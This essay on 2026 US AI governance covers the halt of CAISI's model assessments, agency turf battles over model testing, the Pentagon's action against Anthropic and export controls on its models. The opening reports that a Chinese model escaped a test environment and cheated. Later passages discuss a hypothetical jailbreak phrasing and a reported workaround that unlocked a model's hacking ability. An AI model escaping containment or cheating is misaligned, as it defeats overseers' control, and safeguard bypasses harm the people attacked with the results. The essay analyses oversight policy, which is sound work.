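The case for publishing was still stronger. The American government could not prevent the release, and users would have found out what the model could do within days. In August a researcher reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and lacked the guardrails to stop it from cheating. Withholding the assessment would have left defenders unprepared and barely delayed attackers. The officials who let CAISI publish may have reasoned this way, or they may have just wanted to draw attention to the dangers of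 Chinese AI. Either way, they can't have believed that every public report on a model's hacking ability does more harm than good.

### A score for an unreleased American model

Suppose that in March CAISI tests an unannounced American model that its developer plans to release in May. CAISI finds that the model can take full control of its target in 30 of the 41 Chrome exploit tasks, compared with 20 for the best models in the Kimi K3 study.

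The argument for withholding is much stronger when the model is unreleased. Customers can't buy it yet, so they don't need the score to choose a product. If the score were published, a foreign intelligence service might learn that a valuable target exists, and rival developers would learn that such a score is achievable. Publication could also discourage companies from voluntarily giving CAISI early access.

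Even so, browser makers would benefit from a warning, and the public has an interest in knowing that a large jump in hacking ability is coming. Anthropic evidently thought so in April, when it described Mythos Preview's abilities while keeping the model from general release. CAISI could warn the browser makers privately in March and publish the score when the developer releases the model. By then, customers need the information and adversaries can test the model themselves, so most of the reasons for secrecy are gone. If the developer limits the model to trusted partners, some of those reasons remain, and a longer delay or a rounded score would be defensible.

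### A specific weakness in a safeguard

Suppose CAISI finds a way of phrasing requests that gets a widely used American model to write exploits it normally refuses to write. The method works nearly every time and takes no technical skill.

Publishing the method at once would be reckless because anyone with an account could copy it, and few people besides the developer could fix the problem. The method is a data hazard in Bostrom's sense, and the finding might also meet the test for classification. CAISI should tell the developer immediately and keep the wording secret.

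What CAISI can publish depends on whether the developer can fix the weakness. If a new filter blocks the method, CAISI can later report that it found a serious weakness, describe the general type and confirm the fix. If there is no reliable fix, customers would want to know that the safeguard doesn't work, but even a vague statement would encourage people to look for the method. Related methods might also work on other companies' models. CAISI might then have to keep the details secret for a long time and publish only an overall failure rate.

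This justifies keeping only a few pages secret. In a report like the 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI could move such a finding to a restricted appendix and still publish the comparative scores, the costs and most of the description of its methods.

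## The dispute over which agency should test models

In the spring of 2026, several parts of the government wanted to be in charge of testing frontier models, and one side may have told CAISI to stop publishing in order to win that dispute. On this account, officials objected to the reports because they came from CAISI. Officials may also have sincerely believed the security argument, parts of which are weak, but this explanation doesn't depend on whether they did.

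Most of the evidence again comes from unnamed people, but there is a lot of it, and several news organizations had their own sources for the main events.

### The events of May 2026

Cairncross's office, ONCD, was working on AI security before Anthropic announced Mythos in April. According to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026), he said in February that ONCD was developing a security framework "hand-in-glove" with the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Michael Kratsios directs. After the Mythos announcement, ONCD began drafting an executive order that overlapped with CAISI's work.

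On Tuesday, May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Chris Fall, its new director, said the agreements would help it "scale our work in the public interest", MeriTalk reports. By that Friday, the announcement page was gone from NIST's website.

Accounts of the removal differ. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) cites a source who said CAISI's staff had to take the page down and got no explanation. Uren cites *The Washington Post*, which attributed the removal to "sensitivity" from the White House. The fullest account, Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’* (CNN, late August), reports that the White House asked for the deletion and told CAISI that the announcement would conflict with the executive order Trump planned to sign. All three could be right if CAISI's managers heard a reason and didn't pass it on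 to staff. None names ONCD as the office that objected, although it was reportedly leading the drafting of the order.

The announcement could get in the way of the order because it showed that the leading American developers had already agreed to let the government test their models, which made a new process look less necessary. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, reportedly used this argument on May 21 to persuade Trump to postpone the order, according to *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026). Officials who wanted the order therefore had a practical reason, unrelated to concerns about helping attackers, to play down CAISI's agreements. It is an inference that they acted on it, but it fits the reason CNN reported.

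The *Post* made the dispute public on Monday, May 11. Its article *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, described an administration sharply split over whether to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. One person called it a "knife fight". The *Post* reported that ONCD had proposed a large testing center within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, and that Commerce officials opposed it.

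A third group wanted as little new oversight as possible. When Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", Sacks and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles quickly played the idea down, Axios reports. The May 21 postponement was a victory for this group more than for Commerce or the intelligence agencies.

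The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that the postponed draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate. That is doubtful, because CyberScoop, whose account is more detailed, reports that the NSA would have run the evaluations.

The order Trump signed on June 2 left Commerce with only a consulting role in the classified tests, though it did not create ONCD's center. Commerce had held off the ODNI proposal but still lost the lead. News that the White House had stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments followed a week later.

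### What each side could offer

The NSA is among the government agencies with the most cyber talent, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in public service. The agency was already testing Mythos in May, Defense One reports. It also breaks into foreign networks, so it should be well placed to judge whether a model's attack would work against a defended target, which UK AISI's simulations could not determine.

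The other advantage is access to classified information. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that it is hard for anyone outside government to measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Adler was arguing for CAISI, whose agreements already allowed classified testing, but an intelligence agency could make the same argument for itself.

CAISI's defenders could point to its experience testing models since 2024 and its agreements with the biggest American developers. Insiders told the *Post* that it had built a robust evaluation system and hired specialists with advanced degrees. According to The Next Web, Commerce officials argued that companies would be less willing to cooperate with an intelligence-run center, and that other countries would see its testing as a weapon. The first prediction was reasonable for a voluntary program, but it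 has not clearly come true. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all commented on the August framework despite the NSA's leading role, though they may have felt they had little choice.

The strongest argument for having CAISI test models is that the dangers go beyond hacking. Uren points out that the NSA is not expert in biological and chemical weapons, and argues that intelligence agencies should take part in model assessment without controlling it. But CAISI has a staff of roughly 30, according to Gold, and can't have deep expertise in every field. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories have far more specialists in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, along with secure facilities.

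According to Horizon, Kratsios had already named the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies in mid-2025 as places that could evaluate whether AI helps people make such weapons. At least one senior White House official was therefore open to moving some of CAISI's work long before Mythos, which is good evidence that the dispute was not just a reaction to the new model.

ODNI was an odd choice to host a testing center because the center would have depended on other agencies for staff and secret information. Reuters reports that the CIA had stopped contributing to some ODNI assessments because of disputes over responsibilities and sharing intelligence. As for the NSA, some officials told Gold that its rules for sensitive information would complicate testing.

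The NSA's AI Security Center was already working with CAISI on evaluations, so the government didn't have to choose one agency for its expertise. It was harder to settle who would be in charge and therefore decide what the public learned.

OpenAI publicly took CAISI's side. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that on June 2, the day Trump signed the order, the company released a proposal for civilian agencies to oversee the safety of frontier models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for strengthening CAISI as the federal government's "primary institution" for frontier AI safety. The company wanted CAISI to examine risks beyond hacking, particularly whether AI systems were starting to improve themselves. In the full blueprint, OpenAI acknowledged that only the government has the classified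 intelligence and secure computing that such testing needs, but it saw no reason for a spy agency to run the tests.

OpenAI had an interest in this outcome because it already worked with CAISI and, under its proposal, the evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, made an argument that applies to other developers too. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he argued that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency is the way to keep testing from turning into licensing. A developer cannot easily dispute a secret finding from an agency whose goodwill it needs.

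### Cairncross, Bessent and their critics

Before becoming national cyber director, Cairncross was chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee in 2016 and 2024, and in between he advised Trump's first chief of staff and ran a foreign aid agency, according to Politico's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort* (2026). At his confirmation hearing, he acknowledged he had no technical background in cybersecurity. Both of his Senate-confirmed predecessors had spent decades on digital security in the intelligence community.

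In May, four current officials and five industry representatives told Politico that they feared he was moving too slowly and lacked the expertise to lead. Their complaints included a list of questions his office sent out before meetings with companies, one of which was "What is the most effective role for the government?" Another was that at some of the meetings he gave a short introduction and left the rest to his chief of staff, Lara Smith, who has no background in technology or cyber policy either.

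Three of the officials also said that ONCD had tried to rush the executive order through before other agencies were comfortable with it, and that the agencies resisted the first draft so strongly that the drafters effectively had to start again. So Cairncross's critics accused his office of being both too slow and too hasty. Both charges could be true, since a badly prepared draft can waste more time than it saves, but they make it hard to say what policy he was thought to favor. Frazier infers from the reports of slowness that Cairncross opposed an aggressive response to Mythos, but the attempt to rush the order suggests otherwise.

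Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed hardest for the government to move faster. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, had told him he was worried about how slowly it was responding to threats to critical infrastructure. Bessent and Cairncross also disagreed about which of them was responsible for what, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). By mid-June, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency, according to *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026).

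The *Journal* nevertheless described the June order as a win for both men, according to Gizmodo. They were competing to lead the new process, so the dispute was not only between Commerce and the intelligence agencies. There is no sign that either man was defending CAISI's place in the process.

Cairncross also had defenders. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told Politico that he was "doing excellent work". Supporters and critics agreed that he had become the White House's main voice on cyber policy, which his more expert predecessors had struggled to do under Biden. One of those predecessors, Chris Inglis, had endorsed his nomination. In July, Hugo Lowell of WIRED reported that current and former staff credited Cairncross with working on the hard security problems and not micromanaging them.

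Cairncross's office, ONCD, had roughly three dozen staff, compared with nearly 100 under Biden, and only some of them worked on policy, according to Politico. The president's budget provides for 85. Some of Politico's sources blamed Cairncross for the shortage, although the administration had also cut staff at CISA and the National Security Council, which would normally have shared the work. In June his head of policy, Thomas Lind, was planning to leave.

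These shortages suggest a more mundane reason why the halt covered all the reports. Finding a paragraph that might help an attacker requires a close reading of a technical report. With its small policy staff, ONCD may have found it easier to stop all the reports than to edit them, especially while it was putting a new order into effect. It could have asked the NSA for help, so this is at most part of the explanation.

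### Whether Cairncross could give the order

Section 1500 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, which created the Office of the National Cyber Director, makes the director the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy. He can advise agencies "for their consideration", coordinate how they carry out national cyber policy, review their budgets and recommend changes to their organization, staff and policies. He can use other agencies' staff, but only "with their consent". The section does not change the authority of any department head.

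Nothing in this list allows him to order a Commerce Department unit to stop publishing. But the statute also makes him responsible for "such other functions as the President may direct", so Trump could have temporarily put him in charge of CAISI's publications or had him deliver an instruction. In either case, the authority for the order would come from the president. No published account mentions such a direction from Trump.

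Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who oversees CAISI, could have stopped the reports himself. He may also have brought the White House into running the agency. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI about six months before October 12, or around April.

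If that is true, it would resolve most of the legal puzzle, because Cairncross would have been acting with the secretary's permission. It would also make the May fight harder to explain, since Commerce officials would have been resisting a White House that their own secretary had invited in. Perhaps Lutnick wanted help running CAISI but did not want to lose it to the intelligence agencies. The official may also have had a motive for mentioning the invitation, as the White House was by then blaming Commerce for poor coordination.

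The limits of the statute probably mattered little in practice. In an earlier analysis quoted by Frazier, John Costello and Mark Montgomery wrote that the director has few powers of his own and depends on the president's confidence. Cairncross had the president's confidence, or at least Wiles's. A former national security official told Politico that the White House's top priorities go through ONCD "because Susie Wiles trusts Sean so much". The head of a 30-person unit would have been unlikely to question the legal authority of an official with that support.

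The statute also bars Cairncross, as National Cyber Director, from directing intelligence activities, so he could not have run the ODNI center he proposed. The Director of National Intelligence would have controlled its work. This counts against the idea that Cairncross was simply trying to enlarge his own office, though he would presumably have kept a coordinating role.

### CAISI's directors and its move toward the White House

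The White House had reportedly intervened in CAISI's leadership before the May dispute. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, started as director on Monday, April 20, and was out by Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) cites a *Post* report that the White House forced him out because of his work for Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration.

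Commerce presented the change as its own decision. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department chose Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. If the *Post* is right, the White House intervened in the choice of CAISI's leader seven weeks before news broke of its intervention in the center's publications. Its reported motive in April was distrust of Anthropic, a different motive from fear of hackers or a wish to move the testing elsewhere.

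Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, left after three months. Commerce confirmed his resignation on July 20, and an official said the appointment had always been temporary, Axios reports. Lowell called the departure abrupt. In the weeks before it, Fall had tried to get Anthropic to strengthen the safeguards on Fable 5, and CAISI's staff had worked through the details with Anthropic's engineers.

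That work shows that CAISI still mattered inside the government after the halt. Sources also told Axios that Lutnick had once been out of favor, but that the export controls he imposed on Anthropic in June put him "back in the game". If the halt was meant to push Commerce out of AI policy, it failed within days.

NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over from Fall as acting director of CAISI. Raman had been sworn in at NIST on June 30, after the halt became public. Commerce expected to name a permanent successor to Fall within weeks, but Raman still held both jobs in November, according to ABC News.

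By August some people in the administration were suggesting that CAISI should move to another department or into the White House, Gold reports. In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where decisions on AI were made, Reuters reports. The informal reporting line that two former officials described to the Associated Press in November may be a different stage of the same change.

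Intelligence agencies also gained influence. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of his new Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

Critics of the new reporting line fear that politics will influence CAISI's findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make such policy. Others replied that closeness to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Greater prominence is plausible, since CAISI would benefit considerably if its leaders could attend meetings from which the White House had excluded it. The Associated Press did not report an increase in CAISI's budget.

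The fear has a firmer basis than the hope, because Cairncross, one of the two men who would oversee CAISI's senior officials, reportedly helped order the halt. He could withhold findings from the public without altering them.

### Questions from Congress

The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. It was almost certainly referring to Representative Ro Khanna's letter of August 13, announced by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). Khanna linked the missing reports to the lack of a permanent director and argued that instability at CAISI was weakening its work on Chinese models.

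Khanna wrote to Lutnick, but as one member of the minority party he cannot compel an answer. Budd had already written to Cairncross and Kratsios in June, and only copied Lutnick and Bessent, apparently because he thought the White House controlled CAISI's publications. The reported co-management suggests that Budd chose the more appropriate recipients.

Congress could settle the dispute by passing a law. Gold reported in late August that at least two major bipartisan bills on AI safety and regulation were moving through Congress, but she does not mention a requirement that CAISI publish its assessments. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) praised a proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He urged lawmakers to consider what role CAISI should play "at the center of testing" and how it should work with the rest of government.

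A law that made CAISI the government's main tester would keep the NSA from taking over the work, but would not by itself make CAISI's reports public again. Congress would also have to require publication and specify who may withhold a finding and for how long. Frazier proposes a different reform, which would give the National Cyber Director "primary responsibility" for developing and coordinating national cyber strategy. This might prevent some disputes between agencies, but it would also strengthen the office that reportedly helped to stop CAISI from publishing.

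### What each explanation predicts

The page CAISI had to delete in May named three companies and described agreements with them, but it gave no results for any model. If officials had mainly feared misuse, they would probably have restricted information according to how much it could help an attacker. Gold also reports that CAISI was told to stop communicating with the public and was barred from meetings with other agencies. Barring it from those meetings does nothing to stop hackers, but it makes sense if someone else wants to run the testing.

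The ban on meetings can't have been complete or have lasted long. The *Journal* expected CAISI to keep working with other agencies, and Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington in mid-June. It is unclear whether the instruction to stop communicating was the June halt, described differently, or an earlier and broader order.

The contest for control does not easily explain what happened in the autumn. Once CAISI's senior officials were reporting to the White House, it had little reason to keep the unit quiet to win that contest. Cairncross and Kratsios could have let CAISI resume publishing on American models under their supervision, but it had not done so by early December. The White House also kept the August framework secret, although its favored agencies ran that process. Both facts suggest a preference for secrecy that went beyond the rivalry with Commerce.

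Neither explanation accounts well for the reports on Chinese models. CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, although on security grounds it was among the riskier ones to publish. A dispute between agencies might also have stopped it, because a presidential memorandum issued in June gave the Director of National Intelligence the lead on analyzing foreign AI, according to Horizon. The simplest explanation is that the administration liked the result. On the day the assessment came out, Lutnick posted on X that his team had found Kimi K3 worse than leading American models on key tests.

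The timing doesn't help to choose between the two, since Mythos both raised the alarm and intensified the contest.

Both explanations can be true, and they may have reinforced each other. Officials who considered cyber findings dangerous would want to take the testing away from a civilian unit that publishes its work, and those who wanted another agency to do the testing would find danger the most respectable argument for moving it. Several officials reportedly gave the instruction, and their motives may have differed. A record showing that someone had read a particular CAISI report and marked a passage as harmful would favor the security explanation. Evidence that the instruction went out before anyone had looked at the reports would favor the explanation that officials wanted to move the testing to another agency.

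## Government control over who may use frontier models

The halt at CAISI restricted what people could learn about AI models. During 2026 the administration also intervened several times over who could use models and whether developers could release them, mostly with models from Anthropic. If those interventions followed one policy, the halt would be easier to explain as part of it.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

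The first intervention punished Anthropic for restricting its model too much. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the appeals court's opinion to trace the dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

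On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Trump also used social media to tell all federal agencies to stop using Claude, according to Huamani (2026) in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic.

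Private customers could still buy Claude, but Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. The technology trade association CCIA explains the split in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. She found that officials wanted to make an example of the company and had no articulable basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model.

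Under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, challenges go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25 that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Much of the disagreement was over the act's definition of a supply chain risk, which covers attempts to "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that the definition was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a system without any bad motive, so a company that openly limits what its product will do can qualify as a risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic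 as supply chain risk* (2026).

CCIA warns that the ruling could turn ordinary license terms into a security risk. Its members presumably include companies that sell software on such terms and so have a stake in the ruling, but Henderson made much the same point.

Lin's ruling concerned the other statute, so it remained in effect after the appeals court's decision. Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

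At a hearing in July, the government's lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. Every large model is opaque in this way, including those from the companies the Pentagon kept using. This opacity is therefore a better reason to test models more thoroughly, which is CAISI's job, than to exclude one developer.

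### The Commerce letter of June 12

In June, officials had the opposite complaint, that users could get around Anthropic's restrictions. On Friday, June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a license to provide either model to any "foreign person" in the world, including its own foreign employees. Commerce did not officially publish the letter, but Bloomberg reported its contents.

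Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the letter did not tell it to cut off Americans. It did so because the letter took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

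The security claim came from Amazon, whose researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed their findings to Treasury Secretary Bessent, and the letter went out after what Rasser calls a 24-hour scramble. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more serious account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking ability of Anthropic's more advanced model. If so, the filters separating the public model from the restricted one had failed at their main task.

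Anthropic called the problem narrow and said that other models, some open-source, could do the same things. It also complained that the letter gave no specifics about the government's concern. Amrith Ramkumar, the *Journal* reporter who broke the story of the halt, said on PBS in Sy and Hudgins' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that many of the cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's report considered the government's response an overreaction. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter protesting that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

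The two sides disagreed about how much more a person could do with the workaround than with another model already on the market. In late July, Rasser wrote that it was still unclear what the technical details were and whether any third party had confirmed the claims.

On June 30, Lutnick told Anthropic in a second letter that a license was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Anthropic restored access on July 1, although some accounts say June 30. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

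Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's announcement that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" suggests licensing. The executive order that Trump had signed four weeks earlier says that its testing section creates no licensing requirement, but officials had used a different law to get a similar result for Anthropic.

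At about that time, Gold reports, White House officials also asked OpenAI to restrict its most advanced model to partners the government had approved. OpenAI objected that this approach was not sustainable, and it later released the model widely. OpenAI had no fight with the Pentagon, so the request is some evidence against the theory that the June 12 letter was retaliation for Anthropic's. However, Anthropic received a legal order, not just a request.

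### The disputed legal basis

The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the cybersecurity site HEAL Security, the letter cited a section that lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a military intelligence service. VPNCentral's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5* explains that Commerce can impose such a requirement by writing to a single company, in what exporters call an "is informed" letter.

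Under export law, transferring technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The rule makes sense when an engineer hands over blueprints, because the recipient can take them home or copy them. But a person who uses Fable 5 sends a request to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer. Rasser cites a *Harvard Law Review* analysis for the point that the software never leaves the country when a foreign national uses a model on American servers.

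The government's best reply is that a model's answers can be dangerous even if the software itself is never transferred. A foreign intelligence service that gets a working exploit from Fable 5 doesn't need the model's parameters. But that would be a reason to control particular outputs or users, and the letter covered every foreign person, including customers in allied countries with no connection to military intelligence.

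Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed the first lawsuit over the letter on June 23, arguing that no statute authorized it. Commerce withdrew the license requirement a week later. Courts often dismiss a case once the government has withdrawn the disputed order, so the withdrawal probably made an early ruling on whether it was legal less likely. The government could impose the same requirement on another model.

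### Whether a published assessment would have helped

VPNCentral reports that Anthropic said it had worked with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5 before launch. The US government therefore probably had some findings about the model when Amazon warned about it. CAISI could not have published any findings of its own under the halt.

A published assessment could have helped with the comparison at the center of the dispute. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 included safeguard results for two American models. Similar results for Fable 5 would have shown whether its filters were unusually weak, and scores for each model's abilities once its filters failed would have shown whether getting past them gave an attacker anything new. Publishing these results would not have revealed Amazon's method.

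But a report published at launch could not have described a workaround that Amazon found afterward. CAISI would have had to test the workaround itself, and the three days between the launch and the letter left little time for a careful study. Officials also did not need a public report to get CAISI's opinion. CAISI is part of the department that sent the letter, so Lutnick could have asked it to check Amazon's claim before he signed, though it is not known whether he did.

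Publication would have mattered more during the next 18 days. Customers, foreign governments and the judge in the Legion case had to choose between Anthropic's description of the problem and the administration's, without a neutral account. CAISI could have confirmed in a short statement that the workaround existed and said whether other models could do the same things, without revealing the method. It worked through the safeguards with Anthropic's engineers during those weeks, so it probably learned enough to write such a statement.

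Readers might have doubted even a published CAISI report, because CAISI is part of the department that had imposed the controls. Rasser's solution is a new agency, created by statute, that would review the security of frontier models from any developer. It would have its own legal authority to take emergency measures, as well as protections against capture by industry. His broader complaint is that the government acted on one technology company's word about another's product without any trusted process for testing it. CAISI's reports could have been part of such a process, but officials would not have had to wait for the results.

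### Faster access for the military and intelligence agencies

The administration was also trying to adopt frontier models faster itself. In June the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI, which Axios describes as a sweeping directive for the military and intelligence agencies. It gave them three months to update the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and 120 days to revise purchasing rules to allow "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors".

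Two more tasks were due by October. One was to set up a partnership between AI companies and national security agencies to share threat intelligence, jointly test systems for weaknesses and help protect advanced models. The other was to develop standard methods for testing AI systems used in national security.

The memorandum loosens access for one group of users. Together with the June 12 letter, it could suggest a consistent aim of giving American agencies the best models first and giving them to foreigners later or not at all. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic fits that aim poorly, because the department was removing Claude from its systems while the White House was telling national security agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly. The phrase "multiple vendors" may be an attempt to resolve this conflict, since a department with several suppliers can more easily drop one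 that refuses its terms.

The partnership resembles the information sharing that Cairncross later called for at the Black Hat conference. Axios's summary does not mention sharing any information with the public.

### The British institute's loss of access

On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Within days, reports appeared that Britain's AI Security Institute, which typically tests both companies' new models before release, would not be able to test them. According to a *Politico* report that Kelly summarizes, the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office, ONCD. The first headlines had made it look like the companies' choice.

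A senior US official defended it to *Politico*, saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The official did not claim that Britain had leaked anything or that its tests were unsafe.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access resumed after 17 days. It notes that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models, so it depends on their goodwill. The White House's request showed that goodwill may not be enough, because a company that wants to cooperate with Britain also has to consider what the US government wants.

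The request restricted who could test the models and also affected what the public could learn about them. After the halt, the British institute was probably the best official source of public findings about American frontier models, and delaying its tests would delay its reports. ONCD may not have intended this, and the official's explanation is about who goes first, not about publication. But ONCD reportedly took part in both the halt and the September request, which makes the request the closest link between control of information and control of access.

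### Voluntary terms and self-policing

Much of the administration's official AI policy avoids government control. The testing arrangement under the June order is voluntary, and the August framework leaves out open-weight models. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI.

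The accord's formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Earlier that day he had promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

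The administration asked the companies to choose their own auditors, which is strong evidence that it was not building a licensing system. The companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them. Skeptics told Rugaber and colleagues that the wording was vague and that only liability and regulation would reduce the danger. The administration could still change course, since the accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" eventually.

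The accord is weaker evidence that the administration had become more open, because the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board and the reported terms do not require anyone to publish them. Customers and researchers would again have to trust findings they could not see.

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the federal effort on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter.

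The tasks that Trump announced for the Force were mild. It is to keep America in the lead and consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. The announcement does not give it the power to approve a model or stop a release. Still, Clayton's leadership makes the Force look like a victory for those who wanted the intelligence agencies to have more control. Michael's membership may worry Anthropic, because he called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" during the Pentagon dispute.

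### Tighter control or improvisation

Ramkumar said on PBS in June that the government would be "much more involved" in governing AI and that the previous year's hands-off approach was gone. Events since then have largely proved him right. The administration mostly left developers alone in 2025, but within nine months of the Pentagon's first demand, it had blacklisted one leading developer, interrupted the sale of its best models, tried to limit a rival's release and told both companies whose access to delay.

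Many observers nevertheless saw no plan behind these actions. An AI policy expert close to the administration's discussions told Gold that the situation was "somewhat of a mess". Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's senior technical expert on AI security, compared it to the early days of COVID. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations called the approach "erratic". He thought the administration's original strategy had been sensible: give defenders advanced tools and fix as much software as possible before adversaries catch up. By his account, the June restrictions reversed that strategy by taking the tools away from defenders.

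According to Ferren, the export ban also hurt the United States abroad. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other Group of Seven leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. The administration wants allies to choose American AI over Chinese AI, so it would not have planned to give them this reason to doubt American models.

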